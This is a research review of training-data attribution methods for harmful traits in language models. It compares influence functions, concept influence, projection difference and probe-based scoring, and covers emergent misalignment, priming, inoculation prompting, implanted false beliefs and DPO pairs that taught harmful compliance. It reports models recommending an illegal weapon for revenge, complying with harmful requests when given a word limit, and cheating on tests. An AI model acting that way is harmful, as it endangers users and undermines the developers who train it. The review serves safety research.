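φ = v · a(q)

and the influence formula stays as it was:

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(m)

Kowal and colleagues show that simplifying this formula step by step gives two scores that take much less compute. Their version omits the minus sign, but keeping it makes the signs in the later steps agree.

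Replacing the curvature matrix H with the identity matrix leaves −∇φᵀ∇ℓ(m), which is gradient similarity. This replacement can reverse the ranking of two examples, as in the two-parameter case above.

The chain rule then splits each gradient into two parts. Let J(q) be the Jacobian of the activation, a table of how much each of its entries changes with each parameter, and let g(m) be the gradient of the loss on training example m with respect to the activation on m. Then ∇φ = J(q)ᵀv and ∇ℓ(m) = J(m)ᵀg(m), which gives

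−vᵀ J(q) J(m)ᵀ g(m)

The chain rule for ∇ℓ(m) covers only parameters up to the chosen layer, which is enough because later parameters cannot affect a(q). As a result, concept influence cannot detect anything the model learns in its later layers.

The product of Jacobians J(q)J(m)ᵀ describes how a change learned from m carries over to q. If m is a wrong answer to a sum and q is a question about revenge, the product determines whether learning the wrong sum moves the model's activations on the revenge question, and in which direction. Replacing the product with the identity matrix assumes that every learned change carries over in full and unaltered. The remaining expression, −v · g(m), does not contain q. This is the most harmful simplification for research on emergent misalignment, which tries to explain why what a model learns from one subject carries over to another.

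**Replacing the gradient with a difference.** The vector −g(m) is the direction in which the activation would have to move to fit the training answer better. If x is the training prompt, y the training answer and y′ the answer the model would have written itself, a rough substitute is the difference between the activations on the two answers:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

This is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed for other reasons. Substituting it for the gradient is an approximation by analogy, because a gradient describes a tiny change to one text and the projection difference compares two separate texts.

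The vector filter keeps only v · a(x, y), so it ignores how the model itself would answer the prompt. Suppose one training answer scores 3.0 along the evil direction and the model's own answer to that prompt already scores 2.8, while a second training answer scores 2.0 and the model's own answer scores −1.0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher. Projection difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer, so it gives the first 0.2 and the second 3.0, and ranks higher the one that would teach the model something new.

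| Method | Score | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(m), with φ from an answer's probability | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(m), with φ = v · a(q) | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · a(x, y) | 57 |

The true gap is larger than these timings because they exclude estimating H⁻¹, which only influence functions and concept influence require. Those two methods also require the fine-tuned model, whereas the faster scores use the model before fine-tuning.

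### Half-good, half-bad datasets

Kowal and colleagues compared the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets in which half the answers were good and half were bad. One contains survey questions about politics and religion. Its good answers present several views without taking a side, while its bad answers cite invented documents and statistics, for instance as evidence that Germany caused the Greek debt crisis on purpose. The other three contain medical advice, code with and without security flaws, and school mathematics with right and wrong solutions.

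They fine-tuned each model on a full mixture and used as test cases the answers that a judge rated highest for the trait. They then ranked the training data with each method and retrained on parts of the ranking. The judge scored the new models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

For the evil trait in Qwen, concept influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Removing its top-ranked examples lowered the evil score more, and removing its lowest-ranked examples raised it more. Part of this advantage was expected, because the persona vector comes from a description of the same trait that the judge grades, while an ordinary influence function uses only a few evil answers.

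Kowal and colleagues report that Qwen scored about 1 for evil after training on the full code mixture, but about 10 after training on a subset with the highest attribution scores. They take this as a sign that a small part of the data can dominate the effect. A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is that half of the full mixture was secure code, which protects against misalignment, and a subset that favours insecure code contains much less of it. The full mixture's share of insecure code was also below the three-quarters that GPT-4o needed to become misaligned. Training on a random selection of the insecure examples would show how much the ranking adds beyond removing the secure code. In Llama, the full code mixture caused no misalignment.

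The two low-compute methods, the vector filter and projection difference, did well where the training data resembled the test questions. On opinions and medical advice, they beat ordinary influence functions for the evil trait in Qwen. On mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, as the derivation predicts. A wrong solution to a problem about selling hair clips is not evil in tone, so its activation along the evil direction gives little information. If training on it makes the model more evil, it does so because what the model learns carries over to other questions, and both methods ignore that effect.

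The sycophancy results are weak evidence that surprising examples count for more when the surprise is in the direction of the trait. Projection difference measures this kind of surprise, because it is high when a training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would have. It was the best of the four methods for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic (about 5 on the scale), so the comparison helped to separate examples that would increase the trait from examples that merely matched it. Paulo and colleagues found that the ordinary loss on an example, which measures surprise of any kind, predicted almost nothing. That would fit with the sycophancy results if surprise matters only when it concerns the trait. The evidence is weak because the vector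 filter worked well in Llama for the same trait and datasets without any comparison to the model's own answers.

Real training data contains far fewer bad examples, so Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

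This result is useful to developers because the method that needed the least compute did best, but it is weaker as evidence about attribution. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so training on a twentieth of the data would probably have lowered it however the examples were chosen. The scores also differ by less than two points out of 100.

### Grouping examples by theme

People who read lists of top-ranked examples tend to see the patterns they expect. Kowal and colleagues instead group the training examples with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a very large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable theme. Kowal and colleagues measure a theme's influence by adding up the influence of the training examples that activate its feature.

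They illustrate this with a Qwen model they fine-tuned on the opinions data. When asked about getting revenge on someone, the model recommended an illegally bought weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food among the most influential themes. Concept influence ranked slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalypse, crime, and criticism of society highest. Nearly all of the influence of these themes came from the bad half of the data.

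Concept influence measures a change in an activation and influence functions measure a change in a loss, so their scores have different units. The ratio between their top theme scores, almost 2,000 to 1, therefore means little. The retraining test is better evidence. Removing whole themes from the data in order of influence again lowered the evil score more when concept influence ranked the themes than when influence functions did. The themes are broad, however. The top 20% covered about 70% of the training examples under concept influence and about 50% under influence functions. The SAE also came from a Gemma model, so the themes reflect similarities that Gemma represents, which may not be the ones that matter inside Qwen.

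The revenge example suggests that political content can contribute to harmful behaviour unrelated to politics. The influential examples were survey answers about race, religion and power, while the model's harmful behaviour was giving advice on violence.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of what to explain changes the ranking of training examples a great deal. Influence functions and concept influence use the same curvature and the same training gradients and differ only in φ, yet the correlation between them was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and lower on medical advice. Kowal and colleagues also found that the three methods based on the persona vector generally agreed more with one another than the two low-compute ones did with influence functions.

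Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found the same kind of pattern in a broader comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and applied 12 methods to the resulting 35 models. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, the outputs of a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. None uses a persona vector. Rankings from different families had little correlation with each other, almost regardless of the model. Even within a family, rank correlations were often modest.

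Schoenegger and Roth argue that rank correlation is too strict, because many uses only require judging which of two examples matters more. They took random pairs of training examples and used one method's scores to predict which of the pair another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and text embeddings. Gradient similarity was a good predictor of how influence functions ordered the pairs, even though the correlation between their rankings was close to zero.

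That last combination is odd, because if two methods order 80% of all pairs the same way and 20% in opposite ways, their Kendall rank correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, far from zero. The likely explanation is that the prediction rule is fitted separately for each test example and may use a negative weight, so an exactly reversed ranking also counts as perfect agreement. The correlations can then average out to about zero if the order is reversed for some test examples and not for others. A developer could not use this kind of agreement to remove harmful data, because it doesn't show which end of the ranking to remove.

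Schoenegger and Roth draw the safest practical conclusion, which is that anyone who uses a method that needs little compute to narrow down the data for one that needs more should choose both from the same family. However, agreement between methods does not prove that either is right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check.

### Villains on the web

Language models wrote the misaligned examples in all these datasets. When Vetter and colleagues tried web text written by people, it did not reliably have the same effect. Their experiments are also relevant to where the directions behind misalignment come from.

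The researchers fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned separate versions on sound advice about the same subjects. They then looked for SAE features that were more active in the harmful-advice version than in the sound-advice version. From the 200 features with the largest increases in each subject, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested things like manipulation, sarcasm or an "evil" role. They added each of these features to the activations of a well-behaved model.

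About a fifth of the chosen features made a model misaligned. The strongest was a feature of Gemma 3 27B that activates on requests for an assistant without morals. It made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Random features from the same lists had almost no effect. The size of a feature's increase during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused.

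For 23 of the effective features, Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each document activated the feature on average. The documents came from the open data behind OLMo 3, a stand-in for the four models' undisclosed pretraining data. The top-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, stories of vigilantes, and a good deal of sarcasm. Most came from fan pages and from blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects. For some features, the top documents shared a tone rather than a topic, with no single topic making up more than a tenth of them.

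This ranking method works like the vector filter but uses an SAE feature instead of the persona vector, and it has the same weakness. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for each feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the increased activity did not come with misaligned behaviour.

To test the documents more fairly, Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the text and had a model write a matching question for each one. In a second version, a model used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They made the first version for one feature in each of three models, and the second for the two Gemma models only.

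| Training data for Gemma 3 27B (1,000 examples, higher learning rate) | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Web text by people, selected for the feature | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Web text by people, selected at random | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Model-written pairs based on selected documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Model-written pairs based on random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. Only coherent answers can count as misaligned, so the misalignment rates in these runs are low partly because the model was damaged. A run with 500 documents and a lower learning rate gives clearer evidence because only 4% of its answers were incoherent. Fewer than 1% were misaligned.

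The model-written pairs also worked on a different model. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% when trained on pairs based on documents that activated Gemma 3's feature. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with selected documents as with random ones. That difference can't be attributed to the feature alone, because a judge model had also screened the selected documents for harmful content, but not the random ones.

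It is unclear what the rewriting adds. It could be the format of a question with a direct answer, or the way language models phrase things, and testing answers written by people in the same format would separate the two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. An answer to a user's question presents the villain as the assistant, which a few thousand words about a villain do not. The early appearance of the evil direction in OLMo 3 fits this account. Finding out whether the web documents created the character in the first place would require pretraining a model without them.

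## Surprising statements: when one text spreads into unrelated answers

When a model trains on thousands of examples together, it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoided this problem by inserting a single text into a model's training and comparing the model before and after. They did this separately for 1,320 texts. The lower the probability the model assigned to a text's key word before training, the more that word later turned up in answers to other questions.

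### One text at a time

The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the texts, which cover colours, places, jobs and foods. The 12 keywords, three for each theme, include vermilion, Tajikistan, electrician and haggis, and 110 texts lead up to each keyword. The texts range from plain true facts to randomly shuffled words, and include rambling stories and false encyclopedia articles.

Sun and colleagues used models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. While training a model on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles, they replaced one of the eight examples in each minibatch, the group of examples used for a single update, with the chosen text. They did this for 20 consecutive minibatches with the instructions and 40 with Wikipedia. The text therefore made up an eighth of the data during that time, much more than it normally would.

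Two scores describe the result. Let k be the keyword, c the passage before it, and t an unfinished test sentence on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand. P is the probability that the model gives k as the next word.

Memorisation = P(k | c) after training ÷ P(k | c) before training

Priming = the average over all t of P(k | t) after training ÷ P(k | t) before training

Memorisation measures how well the model learned the text itself, and priming measures how far the keyword spread. Since no probability can exceed 1, the maximum memorisation score depends on the keyword's starting probability in the text: a keyword that starts at 0.1 can score at most 10, while one that starts at 0.001 can score up to 1,000. Priming's starting probabilities depend only on the keyword and the test sentences, so they are the same for all 110 texts that share a keyword, and those texts can be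 compared fairly. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand gets a priming score of 100 but might still never appear in an answer. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled the models' continuations and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often.

One text opens with a false claim about cold air in hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also applied the word to sand, human skin and polluted water, describing the water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The word replaced answers the model had previously given confidently, such as grey for sand.

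### What predicts the spread

Before training, Sun and colleagues measured eight properties of each text, including its length, its readability, the model's loss on the whole text and the probability of the keyword. The keyword's probability correlated most consistently with priming. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held across the three model families, two sizes of PaLM 2, and versions with and without instruction tuning.

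The loss on a whole text measures surprise at all its words, including those that don't express a position, which may partly explain why it was such a poor guide to influence in the bad advice that Paulo and colleagues studied. To predict a change of stance, a researcher would probably need to measure surprise only at the words that express the position.

Three appearances of the text were enough to make the link between keyword probability and priming clear, even when the text appeared only once in every 20 minibatches, or three times in about 480 examples. When two texts on different themes were inserted during the same run, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

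Priming was much weaker outside the keyword's theme, so a text about vermilion had little effect on sentences about countries or jobs. The link between the keyword's probability and priming was also much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the model's prompt instead of training on it. This spread therefore comes mostly from changes to the parameters and is strongest between similar subjects.

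### Two ways to reduce it

A correlation does not show whether the low probability causes the spread. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the four texts with the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and had a model rewrite them to make the keyword less surprising. In one original text, the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. In the rewritten version, the banana is first described as bright red-orange, and then the colour is named as vermilion. The false claim is the same, but the words before the keyword now make it easier to predict.

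This "stepping-stone" method cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the original text. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The test used the most extreme texts, so some decrease was likely on a second run anyway, but simple rewording and adding the claim's logical consequences both reduced priming less. Besides changing probability, the rewriting gives the model a narrower lesson, that vermilion follows a mention of red-orange, which might limit the spread by itself.

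The second method changes the parameter update instead of the text. Sun and colleagues compared the parameters before and after training and cancelled the largest 8% of the changes. They found this method by accident. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes had preserved both memorisation and priming, but keeping only a lower-ranked 15% had reduced priming.

| Median reduction in priming | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
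|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Cancelling the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

Memorisation stayed largely intact in every case, and cancelling the largest changes didn't make PaLM 2 worse at predicting Wikipedia text. A model can therefore learn a surprising statement without spreading it nearly as far into unrelated answers. Cancelling only 4% of the changes had a mild effect. Nobody has explained why the largest changes affect priming so much more than memorisation.

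### Why a surprising word has a large gradient

A language model computes a number called a logit, z, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. If p is the probability of the correct token, the loss is

−log p = −z + log(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Its size, 1 − p, is the factor that Yu and colleagues removed to improve their attribution scores. This factor never exceeds 1, while the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero.

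| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Size of the gradient | Steps to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 8 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.99999 | 13 |

The last column shows the result of a simplified calculation in which each step raises the correct token's logit by 1 − p and leaves the other logits unchanged.

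The size of a single gradient cannot explain the threshold at one in a thousand. Keywords with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 are on opposite sides of it, but their gradients are 0.99 and 0.9999. The number of training steps may explain it better, because a less likely word keeps producing a nearly maximal gradient for longer. Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that learning a surprising text requires a greater change in probability and that this change also affects unrelated answers. Priming rose with memorisation over the first five updates in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

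There is separate evidence that unlikely tokens change a model's other predictions. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers according to a reward. They showed that the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. When they updated a Qwen model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of the most likely tokens changed more than when they updated it using the most likely tokens alone.

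Many of these changes were in the wrong direction. Among tokens with a probability above 0.75 that should have become more likely, normal training raised the probability of slightly fewer than half.

*ProFit* (2026), which derives the 1 − p factor for SFT, separates size from direction. The gradient for the parameters is

∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − e)

where p is now the list of all the token probabilities, e is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other, and J is a table of how much each logit changes with each parameter. Surprise affects p − e. Whether the update also changes a stance depends on J, which reflects how the model processes this particular text.

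Suppose a rare street name produces a gradient of length 0.999 whose cosine with the direction of some stance is 0.01, while a more predictable word, such as "should" in a moral claim, produces a gradient of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.3. Multiplying length by cosine gives the change in the stance, which is about 0.01 for the street name and 0.15 for "should", so the less surprising word has about 15 times the effect. This account fits the finding that priming was strongest within a theme, and the finding by Li and colleagues that misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data.

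### From words to opinions

Sun and colleagues measured word associations and facts, such as whether a model calls sand vermilion. They did not measure opinions, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with political or moral claims. But several studies have varied how expected a preference or trait is and measured what else changed.

Among these examples, statements of taste are the closest to opinions. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture, including a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. Popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still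 had an effect when the answers stated them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for a Qwen model.

Unpopular tastes may affect unrelated stances because they are surprising, or because the model associates them with a hostile or provocative character. The second explanation is possible because Woodruff got the idea from models that were already misaligned, which tended to express such tastes. A commenter on the post proposed testing this by presenting the same tastes where they are normal, such as in a doom metal forum. If surprise causes the effect, it should shrink there.

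Inoculation prompting comes closer to this kind of test because it changes how expected an answer is without changing the answer. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a sentence asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then tested the model without that sentence. When the sentence was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", training on the unpopular tastes or on insecure code caused far less misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the trait "less surprising", which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. For insecure code, a similarly worded sentence that did not mention the flaws did not reduce misalignment.

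They also manipulated the expectation by first teaching a Qwen model that it writes in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in Spanish written in capital letters, with one of these sentences in the prompt. The sentence about Bob reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The sentence about Alice reduced the spread of capital letters, but less effectively. Neither sentence mentions language or capitals, so the protection must have come from the expectations the model had learned.

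Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, compared many such instructions. They measured how strongly each one brought out a bad habit before training and how well it prevented the model from learning that habit. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57 for both sycophancy on mathematics problems and cheating on programming tests, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In a fifth case, which used an untuned Qwen model, no instruction brought out any cheating, yet some still prevented the model from learning to cheat. This result neither supports nor refutes the surprise account, because an instruction can make cheating more probable without making it common enough to show up in a sample.

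Alternatively, the model may learn the trait fully but tie it to the added sentence, so that the trait disappears when the sentence is removed. This would also explain all of these results. Tan and colleagues found some evidence for it, since certain prompts could still bring out the misalignment after training.

Research on implanted beliefs suggests that more surprising claims can instead have weaker effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each of 24 false claims. Claims that were wrong but conceivable became firm beliefs, which the model used in other tasks and defended in arguments. Results were weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge, which should be the most surprising. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as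 false when asked to find the error in a text.

The two findings are compatible if a model can spread a claim without firmly believing it. Slocum and colleagues also found that their models brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions, until the researchers mixed in ordinary web text and put a masked tag before each invented document. A highly surprising statement may therefore appear in more answers and still be easier to argue the model out of. Studies of stances should test whether the model keeps a position when challenged, as well as count how often the position appears.

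### Influence that changes during training

How surprising a text is depends on what the model has already learned, so the same text can be surprising early in training and predictable later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that a text's influence also changes during training and can reverse.

Lee and colleagues trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. At the first stage, the example "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. At the second stage, "dog" made the network worse at "sparrow", because the network had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training gave the same pattern. When they left an example out for only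 a short period, the effect was largest if that was the period in which they had estimated its influence to be highest.

They estimate influence without the Hessian. They sample many slightly altered copies of the model at one point in training and check whether the loss on one example rises and falls with the loss on another. When the model is moving from one solution to a different one, some copies fall on each side, and this adds a term to the covariance between the two losses:

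q(1 − q) × (gap for example 1) × (gap for example 2)

Here q is the share of copies that use the first solution, and an example's gap is the difference between its average losses under the two solutions. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the copies are evenly split and 0.09 when 90% of them use one solution. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially for examples on which the two solutions disagree.

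Very early in the training of the Pythia language models, opening and closing brackets and similar marks made one another easier to predict, but they began to make one another harder to predict as the models learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text started to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000. In a small language model, giving such patterns extra weight just as the relevant circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

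These results concern grammar and categories, and nobody has traced a stance in the same way. If stances behave similarly, a score from the finished model can have the wrong sign for an example that mattered early on. If scores are instead added up over all of training, opposite effects can cancel. An example that raises a stance by three units at one stage and lowers it by three at another gets a total of zero, even though leaving it out of only one of those stages would change the result.

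## Contested requests: preference pairs that teach opposite lessons

A request is contested when preference data contains contradictory examples of how to answer it. When a user asks for something in poor taste, one training pair may prefer the answer that complies, while another pair on a very similar request prefers the refusal. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour to pairs of this kind in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

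The behaviour appeared in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it complied with many of them if they included an instruction about the answer's form, such as a word limit, and only then. On one request that the SFT model always refused, the DPO model complied in 95% of its answers when the request included a word limit and in none when it didn't.

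Xiao and Aranguri measured the behaviour on 120 requests from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A judge model graded 100 answers to each request. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. The harmful examples were already among the 378,000 pairs that the developer used for DPO, whereas in most of the experiments on bad advice they were planted.

### Matching a behaviour to a preference pair

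The method needs requests that isolate the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added instructions about form. They kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO model and only when the instruction was included.

Let a(x, y) be the average activation of the SFT model at one layer while it processes answer y to request x. The vector for the behaviour is

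b = the average over the 150 requests of a(x, DPO model's answer) − a(x, SFT model's answer)

and the vector for a training pair is

d = a(x, accepted answer) − a(x, rejected answer)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between b and d. A high score means the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's. The vector d is similar to the projection difference, but the rejected answer replaces the model's own.

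To check that b represents the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that included an instruction about form, but hardly more often with those that did not.

### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping sources

The retraining tests started from the SFT model and repeated DPO on altered data.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in the harmful behaviour |
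|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Drop all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset. Removing them did not noticeably affect the model's performance on mathematics or instruction following, but swapping their labels slightly lowered its mathematics score. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

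The DPO loss explains why swapping can do more than removal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write out its gradient. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The margin Δ measures how much further the model has moved towards the accepted answer than towards the rejected one since DPO began. The direction in which the pair pushes the parameters is

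β(1 − σ(Δ))(g₁ − g₂)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the accepted and rejected answers, and β is a constant. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of g₁ − g₂. At the start of training, Δ is zero for every pair, so a swapped pair produces an update of the same size in the opposite direction. Swapping a pair's labels therefore changes the total update by twice as much as removing the pair.

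If effects simply added up, swapping would have reduced the behaviour by 126%, which is impossible because its rate cannot fall below zero. The actual reduction was 78%. One likely reason for the gap is that the factor 1 − σ(Δ) shrinks as the model learns to prefer the accepted answer. Once most pairs favour refusal, the model learns that preference quickly and each further pair adds little.

The 84% is not directly comparable with the other two figures. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four whose accepted answers appeared most often among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair that included an answer from any of those four. If all 20 models had contributed equally, that would remove about 37% of the dataset, or nearly 140,000 pairs. The choice of models still mattered, because different scorers picked different sets of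 four and some sets worked better than others. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 requests instead of by the average.

### The probe against its competitors

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with a judge model and a gradient method. The judge model rated the toxicity of both answers in every pair and ranked pairs by the difference. The gradient method ranked pairs by gradient similarity to the 150 requests, using a small adapter trained on 5% of the data. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about full influence functions.

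Removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour most when the probe chose them, but at the smallest removal tested, the judge and the gradient method both did better. The probe's advantage therefore came from further down its ranking, where it still found pairs that affected the behaviour. These results give someone who plans to inspect only a few pairs no reason to prefer the probe, apart from its lower price.

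Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The probe and gradient figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 requests that both methods used. That search took 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the instruction, from two models, so a judge had to grade 3.2 million answers. The judge method graded about 756,000 answers to score the entire training set. The probe is cheap for a developer who already has suitable requests or wants to score many datasets, but it may not be for a single investigation.

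### Similar requests at both ends of the ranking

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complies and the rejected one refuses. These pairs concern crude or sexual comedy about real and fictional people, and verse that mocks a public figure's looks. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refuses. These concern sexual stories and role play, exaggerated insults and, in one case, a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Scores range from 0.57 to 0.59 at the top and from −0.57 to −0.63 at the bottom. It would be hard to guess from the requests alone which end of the ranking a pair came from.

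These opposite labels come from the way the dataset was built, not from a dispute between people. For each request, the dataset's developer, Ai2, had several of the 20 models answer and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Ai2 used the answer with the best grade as the accepted one and chose the rejected one at random from the rest. Whether a borderline request taught compliance or refusal therefore depended on which models answered and how GPT-4o graded their answers.

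Xiao and Aranguri describe many of the top-ranked pairs as mislabelled because the accepted answer complies with a harmful request. That is reasonable if the aim is a model that refuses such requests. But many people would see nothing wrong with a mocking poem. They would say the mistake is at the other end of the ranking, where the accepted answer refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme.

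A second analysis found the same conflict without starting from any particular behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri computed the two kinds of vector for random test prompts and random training pairs, and grouped those with similar patterns of cosine similarity. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The training pairs rewarded compliance in one group and refusal in the other.

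### Contested or simply relevant?

The scoring method would put contested requests at both ends of the ranking even if being contested made no difference, so this pattern doesn't show that contested examples dominate what a model learns. Swapping the answers in a pair turns d into −d, which reverses the sign of its cosine with b. Any pair in which one answer refuses and the other complies will therefore tend to land near one end or the other, depending on which answer is labeled as preferred. A pair about arithmetic will land in the middle. If a dataset contains borderline requests with both labels, those requests will fill both ends because they are the most relevant to refusal.

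The DPO gradient suggests how disagreement could matter. Suppose 100 pairs all concern the same choice between complying and refusing, so they share one margin, and training continues until that margin settles.

| Pairs for compliance | Pairs for refusal | Final σ(Δ) for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | close to 1 |
| 90 | 0 | close to 1 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.56 |

When all the pairs agree, removing ten changes almost nothing because the other 90 push the model in the same direction, but when they are split, removing ten from one side shifts the result. On this simplified account, only relevant pairs can affect refusal, and a few of them make more difference when the pairs disagree. Real training usually stops well before the margin settles, so the difference between the two cases would be smaller in practice.

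Nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would require removing equal numbers of pairs from requests with split labels and requests with consistent labels, after matching the two groups on probe scores.

Indirect evidence suggests that the balance of labels matters most. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, the preference dataset behind OLMo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs. They used an SAE to group related features of the answers, and measured how much more often each group was active in accepted answers than in rejected ones. This difference predicted which features would become more or less common after DPO on Dolci, with an R² of 0.9, accounting for about 90% of the variation between groups. The prediction uses only the balance between accepted and rejected answers, which leaves little variation for disagreement between pairs to explain.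 However, that figure covers features of every kind across the whole dataset. For predictions about particular kinds of request, R² fell to 0.58, which leaves more variation that other factors could explain.

In this study, DPO also made four models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, less likely to refuse harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, describes many of the pairs responsible for this change as requests that use a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer. The accepted answer goes along with the fiction, and the rejected one refuses.

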